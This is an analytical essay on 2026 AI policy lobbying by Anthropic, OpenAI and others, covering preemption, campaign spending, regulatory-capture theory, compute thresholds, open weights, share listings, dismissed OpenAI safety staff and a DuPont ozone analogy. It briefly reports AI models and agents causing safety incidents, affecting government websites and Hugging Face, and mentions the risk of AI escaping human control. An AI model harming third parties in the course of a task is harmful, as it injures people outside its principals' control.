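OpenAI has drawn a similar complaint about preemption. In the spring of 2026 it expanded its lobbying staff with hires from Meta, TikTok and Google and adopted an approach "styled on political campaigns", according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). In June it published a blueprint for incorporating recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, later argued for the company's position in a blog post about raising standards for frontier AI governance.

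Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI safety law, responded that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) also reports OpenAI's answer that it had engaged with both parties, the administration and statehouses across the country.

OpenAI's history supports Bores on preemption, since Lehane had already asked the White House for relief from state rules in 2025. Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* lists OpenAI among the companies seeking a blanket override of state AI laws. The 2026 blueprint is a better offer than the 2025 one because it would at least put the states' existing rules into federal law. But a national law that copies today's state rules and forbids stricter ones would freeze them at a time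 when OpenAI expects models to change very quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different positions, but both came to support some federal rules on frontier safety in exchange for taking some power from the states. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's draft was specific enough for critics to find its faults.

### Money for the midterms

The two labs and their executives have spent far more on elections than on registered lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million given before the midterms by donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to industry-linked groups, some of them super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and others that do not have to disclose their donors. The Center, which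 campaigns for stricter election finance rules, thinks the AI industry is copying cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily on elections to fend off regulation.

Two rival groups have dominated the contest over AI safety.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Main backers** | Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
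| **Money** | Planned to spend $125 million in 2026 | $40 million from Anthropic |
| **What it wants from candidates** | Lighter regulation of AI | Transparency for frontier models, a federal framework and chip export controls |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported Anthropic's first donation, made in February, and its opponents' budget. AI Productivity described the two policy programmes, neither of which included pacing or an agreement with other countries. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, the same month as the employees' letter. The two donations total $40 million, about six times what the company reported spending on lobbying in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined.

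The first big test was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Leading the Future attacked Bores. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, part of a $10 million effort by groups tied to Anthropic. He lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. One primary cannot show how much the advertising mattered, since voters had other reasons to choose between two Democrats. As of September, Public First Action had used little of its money, though it had spent about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, who had called government oversight essential.

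Anthropic also has a conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates from both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Meta set up committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support friendly candidates in state elections. State legislatures were producing most of the binding American rules on AI.

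Brockman's donations complicate OpenAI's support for limits on superintelligence. He and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in all of 2025. In November he and Altman published OpenAI's memo calling for those limits. Trump, whose committee he had funded, opposed slowing AI down, and Leading the Future was trying to elect a Congress that would regulate AI lightly. The donations were personal, and Brockman may have made them for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI development. A senator could still reasonably see them as a reason to doubt how much OpenAI's leaders wanted the limits in the memo.

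The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Both groups support candidates in both parties, so the result does not show which group prevailed. It did make the industry's political donations riskier. Before the election, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Curi that Democrats should make that money an issue in itself.

### What officials complained about

By late October, people in Washington had grown tired of hearing from AI executives. Curi's sources in both parties wanted them to build their products safely and say less, as the heads of other industries do. The executives alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes at the same event. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's value to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his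 "panic-inducing commentary".

No company could satisfy all of its critics. Moreno wanted less alarm, whereas Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought Altman was too willing to accept harm for the sake of AI's benefits and said that billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe. Keeping quiet is also bad advice for a company that sincerely believes its products could be catastrophic, since officials need that information. The complaint about mixed messages is harder to dismiss, because a legislator who hears that AI will cure diseases and may kill everyone still doesn't know what to vote for.

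Officials had a more concrete grievance against Anthropic. Amodei attended the White House event on September 29 without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post on the evening of Friday, October 9. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. AI companies also say that the administration's process for reporting incidents is unclear, and the accord Amodei signed on September 29 did not require any reports. These points don't fully excuse the delay, because Anthropic was asking the government to make its rivals accept outside evaluators, partly so that incidents would be disclosed.

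The draft bill leaked a week after the blog post. Curi wrote that Anthropic's partial retreat made officials trust the company less, because they could no longer tell which version it supported.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also targets of a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which had sent civil subpoenas by mid-October, according to POGO. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the companies' motives for seeking both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. He also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, with which Anthropic says it is working on incident reporting, so the labs have to lobby an official whose agency is investigating them.

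### Which kinds of lobbying worked

Congress was most responsive to narrow requests that already had supporters. The House voted overwhelmingly to extend chip controls to remote rental, and senators put a limited antitrust exemption into the defence bill. Anthropic's filings name the defence bill and three chip-export bills, but not the one on remote rental. Its lobbyists may have helped, but many members of Congress wanted to restrict China's access to chips before the company had any lobbyists. Pacing had no such support, and lobbyists had an essay on it but no bill for senators to co-sponsor.

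The essays changed what people talked about. The UN Secretary-General adopted the word "pacing", and a Republican Senate candidate credited Amodei with changing his mind. But eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Public warnings seem to be better at getting a problem onto the agenda than at getting a particular solution through Congress.

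Anthropic's draft shows how private lobbying can weaken a public campaign. A company's draft bill is normally its opening request, and legislators expect to bargain it down. By opening with a court order, a high threshold and no limit on speed, Anthropic told opponents of regulation that even the most safety-minded lab would settle for that or less. It would have done better to circulate the stricter text first, or to publish the draft itself with an explanation of what was missing.

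Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million shows this is an exaggeration, but opponents of regulation need less money. Leading the Future can succeed by making legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills, and Bores's defeat may frighten them even if its advertisements did not cause his loss. Supporters of pacing need majorities in both houses and Trump's signature.

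## Who would gain from the limits

On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, David Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. Anthropic and OpenAI could profit from some of the limits they have asked for, and many opponents of those limits also have money at stake.

### The theory behind the charge

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A firm with enough political influence will use it to keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for its product, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine. Such firms often win because a few of them gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to fight it.

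Closed-model developers, which sell access to a model but keep its weights private, would likely gain from the limits. There are only a few of them, and open-weight models are a cheap substitute for what they sell. A safety rule that open-weight developers could not meet would remove that substitute.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added that such rules often have a moral argument behind them as well. The title refers to two groups that benefit from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists campaign for the ban on moral grounds, which politicians can cite in public, and bootleggers make money because the legal shops are closed. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, saying the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

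In Yandle's story, the Baptists sincerely support the ban, but it may still help the bootleggers more than it reduces drinking. Similarly, Amodei could be entirely sincere about the danger and still be asking for a law that would mainly protect Anthropic.

### What a $20 million rule would cost

Sacks wrote that compliance brings "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," according to VandeHei and Allen. He also thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

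Suppose the audits, tests and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. If both normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large firm's profit falls from $10 billion to $9.98 billion, and the small firm's $10 million profit becomes a $10 million loss.

The large firm would lose money if the rule drove out only one small rival, though. Even if it took over all of that rival's customers at the same margin, it would earn $10 million but would have paid $20 million. It would profit only if the rule removed more than two such rivals, or one that would have grown into a serious competitor. The charge of capture is therefore mostly about companies that are still small or don't exist yet, which makes it hard to prove or disprove.

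The $20 million figure is also only an assumption. METR's main assessment of Anthropic took about 140 working days. METR did not charge for it, but at $2,000 a day it would have cost $280,000, or less than 0.6% of the small firm's revenue. A legal department and better security against theft would cost far more.

A revenue threshold changes the result. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under a rule like that, the firm earning $50 million pays nothing, and a firm just over the threshold pays 4%.

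Sacks thinks Anthropic set its threshold too low. The draft bill that leaked in October counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. In a post reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that the leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Labs seldom publish these numbers, so the 10²⁷ figure is an estimate.

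The cost of complying with rules triggered by a compute threshold would weigh more heavily on smaller training runs. On chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A compliance bill of $20 million would more than double the cost of that run, but would add only 1.4% to the cost of a run of 10²⁷ operations, which is about $1.4 billion. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold.

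Congress could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and update it, but the threshold might then miss small, dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A capability threshold would catch these models whatever they cost to train. It would also catch a ten-person company that reached the threshold by further training an open-weight model, and that company might be unable to pay. A better remedy may be to fund public evaluators through a levy of 0.04% of each developer's revenue. The large firm in the example would still owe $20 million, while the small one would owe $20,000.

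Sacks has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation, Amodei's own model, partly supports both of them. Flying is very safe, but the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. That was a different kind of capture, in which the regulator relied too heavily on the company it was supposed to check.

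### Limits that protect a leader and limits that do not

Compliance costs would be a small part of the effect of what Amodei and Altman have proposed. A limit on progress could cost a leading lab billions or make its lead permanent.

| Rule | The leading lab | A lab close behind | A start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost for everyone | Barely notices | Barely notices | May go out of business |
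| The same cost above a size threshold | Barely notices | Barely notices | Pays nothing until it grows |
| Cap on the yearly rate of improvement | Keeps its lead | Stays behind | Stays behind, if the cap covers it |
| Ceiling on capability | Loses its lead | Catches up | May catch up |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Loses most, if its models speed up research most | Loses less | Unaffected below the frontier |

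Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability index and its rival scores 80. If nobody may gain more than 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If nobody may go above 110 until safety improves, the leader soon has to stop, and the rival can catch up.

OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of a yearly cap was the kind of rule an incumbent should like, although OpenAI never pressed for it. Its 2026 proposal for limits relative to people would set a ceiling. Amodei's November principles include a waiting period and a ceiling that rises with safety work. Both would constrain the leading lab most, so they fit Stigler's theory of regulatory capture badly. Anthropic's October draft fits the theory much better because it combined evaluations, a low computing threshold and some preemption of state law, but set no limit on speed. A legislator who suspects capture should read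 the bill's text before considering the chief executive's character.

A common limit could also be profitable for all the labs it binds. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If all the labs slowed down together, each could cut its training budget and earn more from the models it already had. Anthropic's shares rose in reaction to its training delay in November, which is consistent with this. Antitrust lawyers worry about such a joint slowdown because the labs would save money while customers waited longer for better models.

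### The open-weight campaign

In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up investor Y Combinator, signed a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI joined later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios credits Huang with rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign.

The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models is not inherently safe, because outsiders cannot see how such models fail and each provider is a single point of failure. They also said concentration weakens competition. They defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft, although American labs had been complaining about Chinese companies' use of it.

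Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Sacks had attacked Anthropic on a podcast shortly before its reply. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He named two American start-ups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

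Stigler's theory fits this dispute better than it fits any of the others. A crackdown on distillation would raise the cost of Claude's cheapest competitors, even if Anthropic wants one only for national security reasons. Chip sellers gain from the opposite policy, because customers who get models for free can spend more of their budget on the hardware that runs them.

### The split in September

Amodei's first essay led other executives to take sides. The fullest account is the Associated Press story *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, carried by KSEV Radio.

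| Who | How they make money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Limits on frontier labs; controls on chips and distillation |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Pacing, and support for open weights |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and closed models | An industry-funded standards body; support for open weights |
| Meta | Advertising | Each lab should set its own pace; wide access to AI |
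| Nvidia | Chips | No new laws; support for open weights |
| Investors in start-ups | Shares in small AI companies | Mostly lighter rules, including those backing Leading the Future |
| Start-ups such as Cursor | Products built partly on open models | They need open models to stay available |

Huang said that "we don't need any new laws" because market forces were already there, and said elsewhere that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has an incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm.

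Market forces punish a company whose product harms its customers, but they work less well when the victim is somebody else. Hugging Face, for example, had not hired OpenAI's agents, so it could not take its business elsewhere. Liability would cover that case, but only up to what a company can pay. A lab worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could compensate its victims for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that most worry Amodei.

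Musk's support for a slowdown may also be convenient for him. He suggested that competitors get a week or two to review each new model before release, since they have "an incentive to keep the others honest". They would also have an incentive to find reasons for delay, and a lab that was behind could learn a lot from the review.

Some positions conflict with the signatories' interests. OpenAI sells closed models but signed a letter promoting free ones. John Schulman, who works at one of the start-ups Sacks was defending, signed the employees' letter on pacing, as did Meta's chief scientist. According to Willison, Microsoft organised the open-weights letter. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, later said there was "no path forward without regulation". Altman wrote that safety work has "significant costs" and that pacing would be worth them, which is unlikely to appeal to future shareholders.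 Their employers' business interests don't explain these positions well, though that doesn't show that the positions are right.

### Should the companies write the rules?

Dave Karpf's objection would apply even if Sacks were wrong about costs. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says he cannot say the same of Altman or Musk. He still thinks companies should not shape their own regulation, because commercial pressure weakens their good intentions. In Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a note to his newsletter's readers, he made the point more sharply, saying that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

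Karpf pointed out that Amodei wants the government to make everyone carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Anthropic would have little to change, while its competitors would have to catch up. Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator on equal pay would depend on people invested in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out.

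METR is not in Andersen's position, because it took no fee from Anthropic and published its disagreement with the company about how dangerous its models might be. But pay is still a problem, and it would get worse if Congress required evaluators at every lab, because the labs would then be hiring from the small group of experts who were supposed to check them.

Karpf went too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and the November essay proposed letting an agency block a training run. But Karpf's point about who writes the law still stands. Noah (2026) made a similar argument in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation but warning against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

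The companies have replied mainly by defending their motives. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and in November that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check the second claim, since they don't know what Anthropic would have earned otherwise. Altman has said he wants the government to control decisions about the pace of development. Chris Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if they held back its own models' progress.

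These replies do not really answer Karpf's objection, because a sincere company can still write a bad law. Congress cannot ignore the companies, which know things about their models that nobody else does, but it can call them as witnesses and have others draft the law. Karpf, citing former FTC chair Lina Khan, also thought the FTC could use its existing powers against AI companies much more aggressively, without waiting for a new bill.

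### OpenAI's share listing

Public statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that a company believes its own warnings. An action is stronger evidence if the company would have avoided it without that belief.

On September 11, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called the timing ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" and said the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. This reasoning is sensible, since new shareholders tend to dislike product delays.

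The delay was not entirely new. In June the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The main consideration then was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, which raised $85 billion before its shares fell sharply. Markets were also unsettled. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that markets were not the reason for the delay. Safety concerns may well have made a likely delay definite, but OpenAI already had a commercial reason to wait when it gave a safety reason.

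The postponement kept OpenAI free of public shareholders, which could help it act cautiously, but it is weak evidence of sincerity because OpenAI could still raise the money it needs to train larger models. By September 29 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu, which would mean giving up only about 2% of the company.

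### The three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

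*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four-page letter and separate posts in which the three disputed this. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. The three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work.

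Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real rule about confidential material and enforce it more strictly against people who make trouble. An employer also has reasons not to publish the details of a misconduct case, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence.

The effect on the remaining staff matters whichever account is right. OpenAI had said in September that it would admit embedded evaluators. Evaluators learn much of what they need by talking to employees, who now know that a colleague lost their job, apparently over how they dealt with METR. OpenAI could repair some of the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by giving METR or a similar group continuing access.

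### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. Karpf had cited the plan in criticizing Amodei in September, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was reportedly telling investors at the time that it could eventually compete for more than $30 trillion of revenue. Its leaked prospectus included both a warning of existential risks and a description of a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

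Cynics see the warning as an advertisement, since a model that could endanger humanity must be powerful. But Anthropic had legal reasons to include it, so it is poor evidence of whether the company meant it as one. Anthropic's other warnings have had drawbacks for the company. Some observers thought they had provoked the government's ban on two of its models in June.

The listing is also weaker evidence of hypocrisy than Karpf suggests. Amodei thinks his "Race to the Top" works best when Anthropic is in front, and staying there takes a great deal of money. Someone who sincerely held that theory would want to list the company, and so would someone who cared only about getting rich. They should act differently later, when a safety measure threatens the share price. Anthropic's training delay was an early and fairly mild test of that difference.

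### DuPont and the ozone layer

Before AI developers, the chemical company DuPont asked for international limits on its own product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer, with about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's, and it resisted regulation for more than a decade. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while European companies went on making them.

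In September 1986 DuPont changed course and backed international limits on CFC emissions. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont had not asked for cuts that deep. In early March 1988 its chairman was still refusing senators' requests to stop making CFCs. About three weeks later, after a NASA-led review found that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, the company announced it would phase them out completely.

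Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected an advantage over its rivals. It was good at developing new chemicals, had made some progress on substitutes, and could charge more for them than for CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. Customers would not pay the higher price unless a rule forced them to. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave more weight to the science and the threat of regulation, and argued that the real advances in substitutes came after the treaty. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and in 1986 still thought they were about five years away. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that European industry suspected the Americans of secretly having substitutes ready.

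The closest parallel between DuPont and AI developers is the fear of being regulated alone. A lawsuit had put the US Environmental Protection Agency under pressure to decide on CFC rules by 1987, and DuPont had already seen in 1978 the effects of American rules that did not bind Europeans. Its position was like that of an AI lab that faces a fine at home while its foreign rival faces none. An international limit was better for DuPont than a national one, regardless of what its managers thought about ozone.

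The analogy fails here because DuPont could sell its customers another chemical that cooled a refrigerator just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have no safer product that does everything a more capable model would do, so a limit on capability restricts what they can sell. A lab with better safety methods might gain if the law required them, but customers would not buy those methods in place of the model. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models bring in nearly all of Anthropic's. Google's position is more like DuPont's because it has other large businesses.

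Limits on CFCs were also easier to check than limits on AI would be. A few companies made CFCs in known factories, and officials could count the output in tonnes, while AI capability has no measure that simple. The CFC treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Anyone drafting an AI law could learn from how the United States handled the profits created by its limits on CFCs. The government gave existing producers free quotas in proportion to their 1986 output. Because the limits would reduce supply and raise prices, the producers stood to collect a windfall from a rule meant to restrain them. Congress responded with a tax on CFCs from 1990, which took part of that windfall for the public while leaving the limits in place.

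### Motive and merit

DuPont's motives are still in dispute, but the Montreal Protocol worked. Countries have phased out nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Whether a company is sincere is a separate question from whether its proposal is good, and the two questions need different evidence.

The best evidence of a company's motive would be internal documents, such as those the FTC may obtain with its subpoenas. The next best is a comparison of the company's public statements with the text its lobbyists hand out, and Anthropic did badly on that comparison in October. A company's willingness to accept a version of the rule that removes its advantage is also useful evidence. Anthropic could, for example, endorse a higher computing threshold or a levy based on revenue.

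The merit of a limit depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, how much time the limit would gain, and how many competitors it would put out of business. METR's measurements, the incident reports and the forecasts of delay are relevant to these questions whether or not Amodei is sincere. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, a law imposing limits would be bad even if Anthropic gained nothing from it.

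Motive still matters when Congress has to take a company's word for something. If only Anthropic knows how fast its models are speeding up its research, a senator should want to know what Anthropic gains from the answer. The same caution applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist whose industry makes its money from start-ups. But Congress can check his complaint about the 10²⁵ threshold by asking developers how much computing power they used and what their audits cost, and then set the threshold accordingly.
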